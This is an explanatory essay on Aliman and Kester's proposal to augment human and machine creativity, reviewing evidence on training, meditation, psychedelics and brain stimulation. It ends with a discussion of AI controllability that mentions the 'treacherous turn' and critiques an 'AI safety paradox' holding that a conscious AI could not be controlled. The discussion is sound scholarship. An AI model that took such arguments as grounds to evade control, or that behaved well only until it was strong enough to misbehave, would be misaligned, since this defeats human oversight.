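# Aliman and Kester's "Artificial Creativity Augmentation" and the Idea of Human-AI Partnership in Creating Knowledge

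## The 2020 paper, its argument and its definition of a creative idea

Artificial creativity augmentation (ACA) is a proposed field of research that aims to make people more creative by artificial means and to make artificial systems more creative. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester introduced the term in *Artificial Creativity Augmentation* (2020), a paper for AGI-20, a conference on artificial general intelligence (machines with abilities about as broad as a person's). They hoped that more creativity, whether from people or machines, would help humanity find defences against large dangers. Aliman later took the narrower position that people create explanations, while algorithms serve as fast but unreliable tools that people have to check.

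In 2020 Aliman was at Utrecht University and Kester at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), they had proposed a way for a society to write, and keep rewriting, the goals it gives to advanced AI. The proposal included improving the people who choose the goals, for instance by letting them experience possible futures in virtual reality before judging them. The creativity paper continues in the same direction and focuses mostly on human beings.

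"Artificial Creativity Augmentation" fills only eleven pages of the proceedings. AGI-20's *Schedule* (2020) lists it in a one-hour poster session on a Thursday afternoon of the online conference. Aliman and Kester synthesised findings from psychology and neuroscience and ran no experiment, so their proposals depend on the quality of other people's studies and of the reasoning that connects them.

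The name "artificial creativity augmentation" is deliberately ambiguous. If "artificial" modifies "augmentation", the name means making people more creative, by means that range from training exercises to electrical stimulation of the brain. If it modifies "creativity", the name means improving the creativity of machines. The paper makes seven proposals for people and three for machines. Neither reading describes a person working out ideas with a chatbot, which a reader today may expect. Aliman and Kester used one name for both because they cared about the growth of knowledge in science, culture, art and technology, not about what kind of thing produces it. They also thought the name might help with public opinion, since many people find human enhancement and powerful AI ethically suspect, whereas research on creativity "could even appear socially desirable".

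### From global threats to creativity

Aliman and Kester begin their argument by naming climate change, AI risks and technological unemployment as examples of the challenges that societies face. Their reasoning would be the same if they had left out AI risks.

The remaining premises are that defending against such threats takes suitable and timely responses, and that some of these do not exist yet, so someone must think of them. Creativity is thinking of new and useful things, so anything that raises it also raises the chance of a defence, though only indirectly. ACA research would not itself yield a better battery or a safer AI system, but would make people and machines more likely to come up with one.

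The premise about fit draws on cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations. Aliman and Kester write of the need for "requisite variety at the right time" but leave the phrase undefined. Carrigan (2024), in *The problem of generative AI from a cybernetics perspective*, states the law behind it: no system can regulate another that is more complex than itself. A defender therefore needs at least as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. Suppose a gardener has to protect a greenhouse against frost, heat and drought, and owns a heater, a set of vents and a hose. Without the hose, drought will kill the plants, however good the heater is. If a new pest turns up that none of the three tools can stop, the gardener has to think of a fourth response before the pest eats the crop.

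This law of requisite variety states only a necessary condition. A defender without a matching response fails, but a defender with one may still fail, and the law doesn't show that ideas are usually what is missing. Governments know of many measures against climate change that they have not taken, and money and agreement seem scarcer there than invention. Kester and Aliman had reason to accept this, since *Sustainable AI Safety?* (Aliman, Kester and colleagues, 2019) stressed education and strong institutions as conditions for governing AI well, and neither is a new idea. The word "indirectly" in the ACA proposal is therefore an important qualification. Creativity helps most with threats for which nobody yet has a workable response, and less with those where a response is known but unused.

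### Creative attackers

Creativity also helps the people who cause the threats. A course or a brain stimulator that helps a vaccine designer find unusual combinations would help a fraudster too, and *Artificial Creativity Augmentation* does not propose a way to stop attackers from benefiting. Attackers were already inventive in 2020. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) report that one fraudster cloned the voice of the chief executive of a UK-based company and obtained about $243,000. They also describe an "incessant attacker-defender race" between researchers who look for inputs that fool machine-learning systems and researchers who try to block them.

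*Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020), which Aliman and Kester wrote with others for the same conference, offers a partial reply. They agree with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that intentional malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety. They argue that prevention will eventually fail because nobody can predict what a creative attacker will do. A society therefore also needs a way to respond to attacks and errors once they occur, and it should combine prevention and response in a continuing feedback loop. They acknowledge the dual use, writing that whoever can create explanations can enable "(or misuse)" requisite variety.

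This is a good reason for defenders to want creativity, since attackers will have some regardless, but it is a weaker reason to raise everybody's creativity. By the law of requisite variety, defenders must find a response to each new kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one gap. However, a published defence can protect everyone who copies it. Which effect is larger probably differs between fields, and Aliman and Kester offer no estimate for any of them.

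Correcting a harm after the event also assumes that recovery is possible. According to the companion paper, AI could pose existential risks, and there may be no recovery if one is realised. The most useful suggestion for such harms is in the observatory paper, where Aliman and colleagues recommend taking an incident that happened, working out worse versions of it that could plausibly have happened, and making policy for those. This is still prevention, but it depends on imagination, so it gives creativity a more definite role than the general argument does.

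### Conjectures and refutations

The claim that nobody can foresee an attacker's inventions goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a society cannot predict the content of its own future knowledge. If someone could say today what a scientist will discover next year, they would already have made the discovery. Aliman and colleagues rely on this argument when they warn that a record of past AI failures is not a sure guide to future ones.

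Popper also argued that knowledge grows through "conjectures and refutations", and Aliman and Kester want ACA to strengthen that process in science. In his account, people guess at theories rather than extracting them from observations, and then try to find out where their guesses are wrong. Even after a thousand patients recover, the claim that a drug works on every strain of a bacterium remains unproven, and one resistant strain would refute it. A theory that has survived serious attempts to refute it is worth keeping for now, but it stays open to further attempts.

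People may therefore produce too few bold guesses, or test their guesses badly. Psychologists of creativity have a theory with the same two parts, guessing and testing. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, traces it to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that all creative thought consists of producing variants without knowing which will work and then keeping those that do. Campbell later linked the theory explicitly to Popper's. A person can also test an idea in imagination and drop it there, losing far less than by acting on it. Aliman and Kester also allow for such imagined tests, which lets them apply the same account to artists.

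### New, useful and surprising

Most researchers require a creative idea to be new and useful. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) added surprise as a third requirement, modeled on the American patent rule that an invention must not be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. He illustrates the difference with two explanations of the Michelson-Morley experiment, which had unexpectedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. These were the Lorentz-Fitzgerald contraction, which physicists proposed from within classical physics, and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Simonton treats the two as equally new and useful because their equations are equivalent, so only surprise makes Einstein's more creative.

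Simonton multiplies the factors so that an idea that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall. An aeroplane made of cinder blocks, for example, is highly original but could never fly. Adding the factors would still give it a respectable score for its originality.

The version that Aliman and Kester cite is the one from 2013. There Simonton defines the creativity of an idea as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

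where p is the probability that the person would have produced the idea straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. All three run from 0 to 1. A useful idea (u = 1) that was unlikely to come up (p = 0.1) and whose value was hard to foresee (v = 0.2) scores 0.72. Had the person been nearly sure that it would work (v = 0.9), it would score 0.09. Simonton's examples of failure are a reinvented wheel, which is not original, a bank safe made of soap bubbles, which is not useful, and a straightforward adaptation of an existing patent, which is not surprising. Aliman and Kester repeat the wheel and the patent with the reasons the other way round, a slip that does no damage to their argument.

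### Implausible utility

Aliman and Kester then adopt a refinement from Sandia National Laboratories. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) keep usefulness as one factor and replace the other two with learning, which is how much an idea changes what people believe. They say a creative idea has "implausible utility", meaning that informed people expected little of it but it proved very useful.

Aliman and Kester divide the process into three phases. In the pre-test phase, people judge the idea by the best current knowledge. Their judgement is a probability distribution, with an average (how useful they expect the idea to be) and a spread (how unsure they are). Tsao and colleagues call the spread "blindness". In the test phase, people try the idea and see its consequences. In the post-test phase, they revise the distribution, and they are surprised if the average has moved a long way.

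The standard example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which he proposed in 1912 and which geologists at first disbelieved. According to Tsao and colleagues, it was confirmed in the early 1950s after four decades of investigation and became the basis of plate tectonics. They call this pattern "disconfirm disbelief", and it is the only one of their six types of outcome that they count as creative. They exclude obviously good ideas that everyone had overlooked and promising ideas that failed, though such a failure may point to a problem worth solving.

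To measure learning, Tsao and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory for how much a person gains by replacing one probability distribution with another. If both distributions are bell curves, with averages u₀ before the test and u₁ after it, and spreads σ₀ and σ₁, then

learning = ln(σ₀/σ₁) − 1/2 + σ₁²/(2σ₀²) + (u₁ − u₀)²/(2σ₀²)

The last term is the square of surprise. The earlier terms depend only on how much the spread has shrunk, and the logarithm dominates them after a large reduction. Learning therefore grows with the square of surprise but only with the logarithm of the reduction in blindness.

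For example, if an idea's expected usefulness rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the spread falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the smaller spread contributes about 0.9 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits) and the surprise contributes 4.5, so the learning totals about 5.4 nats. If a second idea has the same fall in spread but its expected usefulness rises only from 0.7 to 0.8, the surprise contributes about 0.1 and the total is about 1.0 nats.

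| Case | Expected usefulness, before → after | Spread, before → after | Learning (nats) | Usefulness × learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelieved, then successful | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.05 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Expected to succeed, and did | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Expected to succeed, and failed | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.05 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Nobody had a firm view, then successful | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

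The advantage of surprise holds only when the surprise is large. The idea that everyone expected to succeed produces only modest learning, nearly all of it from the narrower spread. The last row illustrates Tsao and colleagues' point that people with no firm opinion cannot be very surprised, so the most learning comes from ideas about which people had some opinion but were not certain.

The third row is more awkward because a promising idea that failed scores 1.1, while a good idea that worked as expected scores 0.8, although the typology counts neither as creative. A usefulness scale that gave the failed idea a zero would remove this oddity. Still, the oddity suggests that the product is only a rough guide and that the verbal definition, high usefulness that people had not expected, is more reliable.

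This measure also conflicts somewhat with Popper's philosophy. Popper prized bold theories because they are improbable, which fits "implausible utility". But he denied that evidence makes a general theory probable, while the formula shifts probability towards ideas that pass their tests. Aliman and Kester use both without discussing the difference. Their practical advice still holds, since both Popper's philosophy and the measure support risky ideas and severe tests.

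### Judging ideas before the test

More importantly for ACA, the measure works only in retrospect. Nobody could have given Wegener's theory its score in 1912. The laser, another of Tsao and colleagues' examples, first worked in 1960, but people recognised its importance for fibre-optic communication only in the 1970s. A society that needs its defences "at the right time" has to choose among ideas while they still look implausible, and most ideas that look implausible are wrong. The calculation also assumes a test that leaves people nearly certain of the result. Such a test is hard to find for a defence against a rare catastrophe, because a decade would probably pass without one even if there were no defence.

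Tsao and colleagues are clear that foresight is a different problem from hindsight, and they make a start on it. They suggest ranking untested ideas by anticipated usefulness and anticipated learning, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

anticipated creativity = usefulness^(1 − α) × learning^α

A safe proposal (usefulness 0.8, learning 1) beats a long shot (usefulness 0.3, learning 5) by 0.84 to 0.53 when α, the weight on learning, is 0.2, but loses by 0.96 to 2.8 when α is 0.8. The right weight depends on how much and how fast the world changes. Novelty mostly wastes effort where little changes, while failing to learn is the greater danger where much changes fast. Human minds may carry a weighting that evolution fitted to earlier conditions, and Tsao and colleagues remark that an "augmented human cognition" might adopt one better suited to the present. This is close to a rationale for ACA,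 and a more specific one than the list of global threats. But it is a conjecture, and the numbers entered into the formula before a test are guesses.

Tsao and colleagues recommend that people deciding which research to fund look for researchers who show "informed contrariness", meaning that they disagree with current knowledge, understand it well, and can point to something the field has missed. Aliman and Kester adopted this as the first of their seven proposals for making people more creative.

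## How people produce new ideas, and seven proposals for helping them

Psychologists usually test creativity with one of two kinds of puzzle. Some, such as listing possible uses for a brick, have many acceptable answers and call for divergent thinking. Others, such as finding the word that combines with "man", "market" and "bowl" ("super"), have one right answer and call for convergent thinking. *Exploring the effect of microdosing psychedelics on creativity* gives both examples and cautions that every available test needs some of both kinds of thinking.

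Aliman and Kester also think it is a mistake to equate creativity with divergent thinking. They follow the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who put convergent and divergent thinking on a continuum according to how steeply a person's associations weaken as they become more remote. For someone with a steep gradient, "table" brings up "chair" and very little else, while for someone with a shallow one, "multiplication" or "glacier" comes to mind almost as easily. Solving a real problem probably requires moving along the continuum, with loose associations while searching for an idea and tight ones while checking it.

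Brain scans are consistent with this account. Three networks of brain regions work together during creative tasks, and people also use all three for ordinary remembering, planning and noticing. The default mode network, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, supplies associations. The executive control network, which includes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, keeps thought directed at the goal. The salience network, which includes the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, regulates attention according to what feels important, which helps with switching between the other two networks.

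### Sightedness and the three modes

Campbell's theory of blind variation invites a comparison with biological evolution, but people usually look for ideas with a goal in mind, whereas biological variation has no goal. Mutations that make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic arise whether or not a patient takes it, and the drug then kills the bacteria that lack them. A person who wants to get a sofa up a narrow staircase thinks mostly about things relevant to that goal, such as the sofa, the stairs and the windows.

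Sightedness is the degree to which a goal steers the production of ideas in this way. It runs from 0 to 1, and blindness is one minus sightedness. The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich distinguishes three modes of creativity along this scale:

- The deliberate mode is conscious and has the highest sightedness. The thinker has strong control, which also restricts the associations.
- The spontaneous mode runs unconsciously and has moderate sightedness. An answer that arrives in the shower, after a period away from the problem, comes from this mode.
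- The flow mode is immersed, largely unconscious action, such as improvising jazz. Aliman and Kester give it zero sightedness. That looks odd, since a pianist is trying to play something that fits the tune, but they add that flow works only with movements the player already knows.

Simonton argued that creativity falls as sightedness rises, because a thinker who can see where an idea leads will find little surprising in it. If he is right, deliberate effort inherently limits creativity, while loosening control produces more useless ideas to sort through. This helps explain why some of the proposals below loosen a person's control over thought and others strengthen judgement.

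### The TEA model

Aliman and Kester combine the networks and the modes in their tripartite evolutionary affective (TEA) model of how the brain generates, redirects and evaluates ideas. Suppose a tenant keeps tripping over her bicycle in a narrow hallway. She first defines the problem, which gives her the task goal of finding a place for the bicycle without drilling into the landlord's walls. In the retrieval step, she remembers things that have little to do with bicycles, such as the rack of pans in her grandmother's kitchen and the sprung rail that holds up her shower curtain. In the integration or simulation step, she combines these memories and imagines a sprung pole between floor and ceiling, with the bicycle hanging from it like a pan.

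Aliman and Kester call the next step an "affective redirection operation", in which her feeling about the idea determines what she does with it. If the pole seems promising but risky, she evaluates it strictly. If it doesn't interest her, she goes back to generating ideas. If it delights her, she may skip strict evaluation and buy one immediately. Suppose she does evaluate it and works out that the pole would have to carry 15 kilograms. She can then act on the idea, refine it by adding a lower hook, or change the goal itself. Perhaps she only needs to have a bicycle every morning and could keep it in her neighbour's shed instead of the flat.

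In the deliberate mode, the executive control network governs the integration step and the strict evaluation. If she had thought of the pole while washing up, she would have been in the spontaneous mode, where control is weaker and there is no strict evaluation. She would then have had to check the idea deliberately, which the model allows because a single creative act can connect several modes. The salience network handles the redirections in both modes. Flow runs mainly in the motor system, so it would help her more with riding the bicycle than with storing it.

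Aliman and Kester call the model simplified and leave its refinement to future work. They assembled it from other researchers' models and did not test it. Some of its parts have independent support. Beaty, Seli and Schacter (2019), in *Network neuroscience of creative cognition*, describe experiments in which people briefly practised recalling the details of a recent event and then thought of more varied uses for everyday objects, which suggests that retrieval from memory contributes. Affective redirection is the more distinctive claim. A good way to test it would be to look for activity in the salience network just before people drop or promote an idea, and to check whether disrupting that network makes them keep bad ones.

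### What the tests measure

The seven proposals for people involve education, practice, sleep, drugs, electric current and the senses. None of them is an AI assistant, and the closest is a training method that shows people other people's ideas before they produce their own. Aliman and Kester expect the best combination to vary with personality and culture.

Most of the evidence on these proposals comes from tests like the brick puzzle, which are very different from the scientific breakthroughs Aliman and Kester want. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, collected 169 studies of creativity training from five decades. Of these, 111 measured only divergent thinking, and just 29 assessed a creative product. A brick test rewards giving many answers or unusual ones. "Implausible utility" requires an idea to work after informed people expected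 it to fail, and nobody taking a brick test builds their idea to find out whether it works. So even a reliable gain on these tests is evidence only about idea generation.

### Criticism and contrariness

The proposal closest to scientific practice is transformative criticism and contrariness, which follows Tsao and colleagues' advice to support informed contrarians. Aliman and Kester expect this to improve the task goals people set and how they evaluate ideas. They also suggest a broad education across disciplines, which should enrich associations, and, for artists, a change in the surroundings that shape what people feel and do.

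They offer an argument for this but no experiment. The closest evidence is on programmes that try to change attitudes, and it conflicts. In *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, Haase, Hanel and Gronau (2022) report that a 2004 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found programmes aimed at attitudes and behaviour the least effective, with a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 for programmes on problem-solving. A 2006 meta-analysis ranked attitude programmes first, but based on only four results. Neither examined contrariness among scientists. A funder could test that directly by choosing at random among well-informed contrarian applications and comparing the work of winners and losers ten years later, although ten years can be too short to judge a contrarian idea, as it would have been for Wegener's.

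### Training and practice

Divergent thinking training has much more evidence behind it. It should act on idea generation in the deliberate mode. Aliman and Kester cite a 2016 study by Sun, Chen and colleagues, *Training your brain to be more creative*, in which people produced more ideas and more original ones after 20 training sessions. Grey matter volume in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex also increased. Aliman and Kester place the structural and functional changes in the executive control network, but by their own list the anterior cingulate belongs to the salience network. If anything, that would suit the TEA model better, since the salience network does the redirecting in that model.

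Other training studies are less encouraging. Fink, Benedek and colleagues (2015), in *Training of verbal creativity modulates brain activity*, had 53 people practise verbal exercises for about 20 minutes a day over three weeks. Two groups took the same training at different times, and only one improved right afterwards. Cousijn, Zanolie and colleagues (2014), in *The Relation between Resting State Connectivity and Creativity in Adolescents*, studied 32 adolescents, comparing eight sessions of the object-uses task with eight sessions of an unrelated exercise. The creativity training did not significantly change how their brain regions worked together at rest.

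The pooled studies show a modest benefit from training. Sio and Lortie-Forgues found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations, which would put about 70% of trained people above the average untrained person. But studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. The average gain was 0.58 in published studies and 0.38 in unpublished ones, and when the researchers corrected for this bias, their estimate fell to between 0.29 and 0.32. At that size, about 62% of trained people would score above the untrained average, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

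Haase and colleagues also found an average of 0.53 across twelve kinds of method, with 0.66 for complex training courses and no sign of publication bias. However, 80 of their 84 studies came from peer-reviewed journals and only one was unpublished, whereas Sio and Lortie-Forgues could compare 48 unpublished studies with the rest. The lower estimate is therefore more credible, though it may still be too high. Of the 169 training studies, 82 assigned people to groups at random, 59 gave the control group some other activity, and one was preregistered (the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data). In only 8 did the first test after training come more than a week later, so it is unclear how long the gains last.

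Divergent thinking may not be the best skill to train. *Employing Verbal Divergent Thinking to Mitigate Cognitive Decline* presents it as harder to teach than convergent thinking, because unusual associations follow no set method. Haase and colleagues also found larger gains in convergent thinking. Since a defence against a real threat has to work, better convergent thinking could be as useful to Aliman and Kester as a longer list of ideas.

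Frequent engagement, another of the seven proposals, relies partly on luck. If each idea has a 1% chance of success, a person who tries ten has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a person who tries a hundred has about a 63% chance. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can test them all, which is realistic for melodies but much less so for defences against a pandemic. Aliman and Kester also think that practice improves the deliberate mode and is necessary for flow. The first of these claims relies on the study by Fink and colleagues, so it has weaker support than the argument for making more attempts.

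### Altered waking consciousness

Aliman and Kester group several methods under this heading that should mostly help the spontaneous mode by relaxing the firm expectations people bring to a problem. The mildest is to tell people to be creative. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, a meta-analysis, found that explicit instructions made answers more original, but not more numerous or varied. This method costs nothing and has better evidence behind it than most of the list.

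Incubation means leaving a problem alone for a while and doing something undemanding. Aliman and Kester cite a 2012 study by Baird and colleagues that reported that mind-wandering helps creative incubation. On the TEA account, the break gives loosely controlled associations time to combine. A break might also help because people forget a wrong approach or are less tired. Separating these explanations requires experiments that compare an easy task with a hard one and with rest.

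For meditation, they cite improvements in divergent thinking. Haase and colleagues put the average gain at 0.66, as high as for training courses. That average includes the study Aliman and Kester rely on, by Colzato and colleagues. It compared two styles of meditation, so Haase and colleagues had to use each group as the control for the other. Across twenty controlled studies of mindfulness, the average gain was 0.42 and was larger for convergent than for divergent thinking, so meditation may well help, but perhaps mainly with convergent thinking.

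The evidence on psychedelic drugs is the most mixed. Kuypers, Riba and colleagues (2016), in *Ayahuasca enhances creative divergent thinking while decreasing conventional convergent thinking*, tested 26 people at two workshops, before and during the effects of ayahuasca, a psychedelic plant tea, with no placebo group. One of the two creativity tests showed no change. On the other, the number of correct convergent answers fell from 14.0 to 11.8, while originality per idea rose from 1.14 to 1.30. Originality per idea was the only measure of divergent thinking that improved overall; neither the number of ideas nor their total originality changed significantly. An answer earned full marks for originality if nobody else in the session gave it, and the groups had only 15 and 11 members.

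Follow-ups after ayahuasca ceremonies found a different pattern. In *Persisting Effects of Ayahuasca on Empathy, Creative Thinking, Decentering, Personality, and Well-Being*, originality per idea was lower than before the ceremony both the next morning and a week later, while convergent thinking had improved after a week. *Sub-acute and long-term effects of ayahuasca on affect and cognitive thinking style* reports no change in divergent thinking and better convergent thinking after four weeks. Many participants had dropped out by then, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

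A placebo-controlled trial of psilocybin by Kuypers and colleagues, which *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* summarises, is more informative. While the drug was active, people did worse at convergent thinking and at some aspects of divergent thinking, but seven days later they produced more novel ideas. If that result holds up, the delay would be useful, because people would have the new ideas when they could judge them again. It is no reason to take the drug, since the volunteers were experienced users and the researchers had excluded anyone with a current psychiatric disorder or significant illness.

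### Active forgetting

People sometimes learn without receiving any new facts. A commuter who has memorised twenty departure times may notice that every train leaves at seven minutes past the hour, and can then forget the list. Aliman and Kester suggest that during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brain similarly erases redundant memories, leaving a simpler structure from which an insight can emerge. This would affect the spontaneous mode, during incubation.

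Their main evidence is a 2019 experiment by Izawa and colleagues, who found that certain neurons in the hypothalamus contribute to forgetting during REM sleep. The experiment measured memory in mice, so the step from forgetting to creative insight is Aliman and Kester's own inference. They also do not explain how people would get more of the right kind of forgetting, other than by sleeping.

### Brain stimulation

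Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, making the neurons underneath somewhat more or less likely to fire. For the flow mode, Aliman and Kester cite an experiment from a student musicology conference in which excitatory current over the motor cortex improved piano improvisation. For the deliberate mode, they cite Adam Green and colleagues, who stimulated the frontopolar cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps people connect separate ideas. The team reasoned that activity there already seemed to support a natural boost in creative thinking, so more activity might increase the boost, according to Georgetown University Medical Center, where the work took place.

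Fifteen people received current for 20 minutes, and sixteen received a sham treatment that stopped after little more than a minute. During those 20 minutes, both groups searched two grids for analogies between pairs of words. Each grid contained 100 combinations, of which 17 were valid. The stimulated group found 20.7 valid analogies on average and the sham group 16.7. Stimulation did not significantly increase the number of false ones, which suggests that it did not just make people less choosy. In a second task, people answered a noun with a verb, and stimulation made their verbs more unusual only when they were cued to think creatively.

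These results are interesting, but they come from a small group of students. The people who built the grids also already knew every valid analogy in them, so no participant could find one that was new to the world. Later work has not settled how dependable such effects are. Chrysikou, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting ideational fluency in a creativity task*, tested twelve electrode arrangements on 246 people because the effects in earlier studies varied so much in robustness. They attributed this variation to differences in sample sizes, creativity measures and stimulation methods.

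Brain stimulation also has no single "creative" setting. Aliman and Kester advise against inhibiting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to free unusual associations when the problem is complex and real-world. They cite *Promoting Creativity Through Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, a critical review that counts selecting appropriate ideas as part of creativity. *tDCS Anodal Stimulation of the Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Improves Creative Performance* fits their caution, since the current that helped with real-world problem solving in that study was excitatory. Green told Medical Xpress (2016) that stimulating the brain outside a laboratory or clinic "could be dangerous and should be strongly discouraged".

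### Sensory extension

The last proposal is to give people new or richer senses, so that they have more varied material to retrieve. A simple example would be a belt that vibrates on the side facing north. Aliman and Kester also mention virtual reality and lucid dreaming, in which sleepers know they are dreaming. They present these as conceivable aids and cite no measured gain in creativity from any of them.

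Haase and colleagues note that by 2018 researchers had already tried using virtual reality to raise creativity. Their meta-analysis also covers a more ordinary way to vary experience, exposure to other cultures, which had an effect size of 0.66, the same as training courses and meditation. This gives some support to the idea that varied experience leads to varied associations, but a person can get such experience without a new sense.

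## Whether machines can create explanations, and whether they could then be controlled

The three proposals for machines fill about one page of the creativity paper. Aliman and Kester think artificial creativity already exists in a primitive form, with very high sightedness because human goals steer it almost completely. If you look only at a finished idea, it doesn't matter whether a brain or a computer produced it. The difference between people and AI lies in the whole creative process. A person can think of an idea, doubt it, try it out in imagination and feel delighted or disappointed, and those feelings influence every step.

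The first proposal is to immerse AI in human emotional life, so that its ideas concern things that matter to people. Developers could start with data from several senses and with goals that include feelings and social concerns, and later add curiosity, so that the AI actively samples the world. An AI that designs hospital waiting rooms might then allow for how frightening it is to wait alone. The second proposal is to give AI social cognition, the ability to understand other minds. Aliman and Kester suggest this because the brain's default mode network, which supplies loose associations, is also active when people empathise, make moral judgements or imagine what might have been. The third is to give AI an experience of the world like virtual reality, involving several senses and its own point of view, because they think human perception and imagination both work this way.

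Aliman and Kester cite no experiment on machines for any of their three proposals. The argument for social cognition is weak, because a machine need not be organized like the brain. The proposals mostly address whether people will care about an AI's ideas, which matters more when the AI is writing a novel than when it is designing a battery.

Aliman and Kester end by asking whether there is a trade-off between AI creativity and AI controllability, and they leave the question open. Simonton's argument about sightedness gives one reason there might be. Loosening the goal that steers a system makes its ideas more surprising and its behavior less predictable. But a system can be very inventive without being free to act if it only proposes ideas and people decide which to carry out. The trade-off becomes serious when a system also acts for reasons of its own.

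### Type I and Type II systems

The companion paper on error correction is about that case. Aliman and colleagues divide all systems into two types. A Type II system can act independently, intentionally, deliberately and consciously, and it can craft explanations. It can ask what could have happened, how and why, and what it could have done. Human beings are Type II. Type I covers every system without all these abilities, including the AI of 2020. A satnav that finds a new way round a traffic jam is Type I if it cannot ask why the jam formed, or whether an earlier warning would have helped.

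A system's type does not indicate how intelligent or dangerous it is. A superintelligent system could be Type I, and a Type I system could cause an existential catastrophe if someone designed it badly or maliciously. Some AI safety researchers fear a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. By Aliman and colleagues' definitions, only a Type II system could betray anyone. A Type I system can only seem to, and its designers remain responsible. Aliman and colleagues stress this because psychologists have found that people see more intention in a machine when they think it has caused harm.

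The definition ties explanation to consciousness, but a system might have one without the other. Aliman and colleagues assume that a system with these abilities would not be a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. They cite the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argued that a non-conscious version of himself could never formulate the puzzle of consciousness. A language model can now write out that puzzle because its training data includes people's descriptions of it. A useful test would therefore need a system that had never been exposed to the puzzle.

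### Deutsch, Goertzel and the Bayesian brain

The physicist David Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean an artificial creator of explanatory knowledge. A tide table lets a sailor predict high water, while the theory that the Moon's gravity pulls on the sea explains why high water comes when it does. The theory also applies to a planet with two moons, for which nobody has a tide table.

Deutsch follows Popper in holding that people guess at explanations and then criticise them. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*, apply this view to machine learning. A trained model assigns more probability to whatever fits its data, and Popper denied that knowledge grows that way. They compare AI to a calculator, which helps scientists but formulates no explanations. Deutsch thinks AGI is achievable, but that someone must first work out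 how people form and criticise explanations, which is a problem in philosophy. In 2012 he wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and an editor of the 2020 proceedings, replied that the obstacles were hardware, funding and the difficulty of integrating the parts of a mind. He warned that Deutsch's view would slow progress dramatically if many people adopted it.

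Aliman and colleagues, who thank Deutsch for feedback, take a position between the two. They accept his principle that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is possible, and conclude that an artificial Type II system must be possible. But they reject his claim that creativity can't be explained by a Bayesian account of the mind, in which the brain keeps making predictions and revising their probabilities. In their account, the brain uses a goal to narrow its search, predicts what might satisfy that goal, and keeps the best candidates. An insight seems to come from nowhere because the unconscious steps are lost before the solution becomes conscious. They treat Popper's philosophy as a guide for science rather than a full description of the brain.

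The Bayesian brain account explains how a mind searches, but is less convincing about where a new kind of hypothesis comes from. A doctor weighing up a cold, flu and hay fever can become surer of one of them, but revising those three probabilities will never add a disease that nobody has described. A defender of the account can answer that the brain builds new hypotheses by recombining old ones, like the tenant who combined a shower rail with a pan rack. It is an open question whether recombination is enough to produce something like general relativity. Aliman and colleagues decline to predict which discipline will produce a Type II system.

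Evolution raises a different difficulty for Deutsch, who accepts that natural selection creates knowledge although mutation is blind. In *What Breadth Reaches*, Stafiniak and Anthropic's model Claude ask why training a neural network should not create knowledge too. Training also tries variations, keeps what works and ends with a structure that can't be changed much without getting worse. One reply is that training selects for low error and not for good explanations, but they doubt that evolution selects for explanations either. The comparison is imperfect because training calculates which changes will reduce the error and mutation does not. But it counts against the claim that trained systems contain no knowledge. Deutsch could still hold that neither bacteria nor neural networks create explanations.

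### The AI safety paradox

If someone built a Type II system, Aliman and colleagues think it would deserve rights similar to a human being's, and they report that Deutsch and Goertzel would agree. Such a system would also raise what they call the AI safety paradox, that control and value alignment are "conjugate requirements". The metaphor comes from physics, where position and momentum are conjugate because the more precisely a particle's position is defined, the less precisely its momentum is.

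They argue that developers can control a Type I system fairly easily, for instance through its goal function, but that it understands too little to model human morality. A Type II system would understand enough for people and machines to influence each other's values and develop new ones together. But nobody could control it in the same way, because its behaviour would depend on knowledge it had not yet created.

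The conclusion is too strong, because people can limit actions without predicting ideas. A bank cannot foresee what its clerks will think of, but requiring two signatures on large payments still restricts a dishonest clerk. Understanding values also doesn't mean sharing them. A con artist, for example, can understand a victim's values without holding them. Aliman and colleagues allow for this, since their list of risks includes a Type II system that does harm on purpose. The paradox is more useful as a warning that methods for controlling tools may not work on something like a person.

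For Type II systems, Aliman and Kester recommend correction rather than prohibition. They say people should grant such a system moral status, avoid harming it and give it reliable knowledge early in its development, while red teams and an international response group prepare for malicious uses. Following this advice requires being able to recognise a Type II system, since people could otherwise give rights to a tool or enslave a person.

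### From possible to impossible

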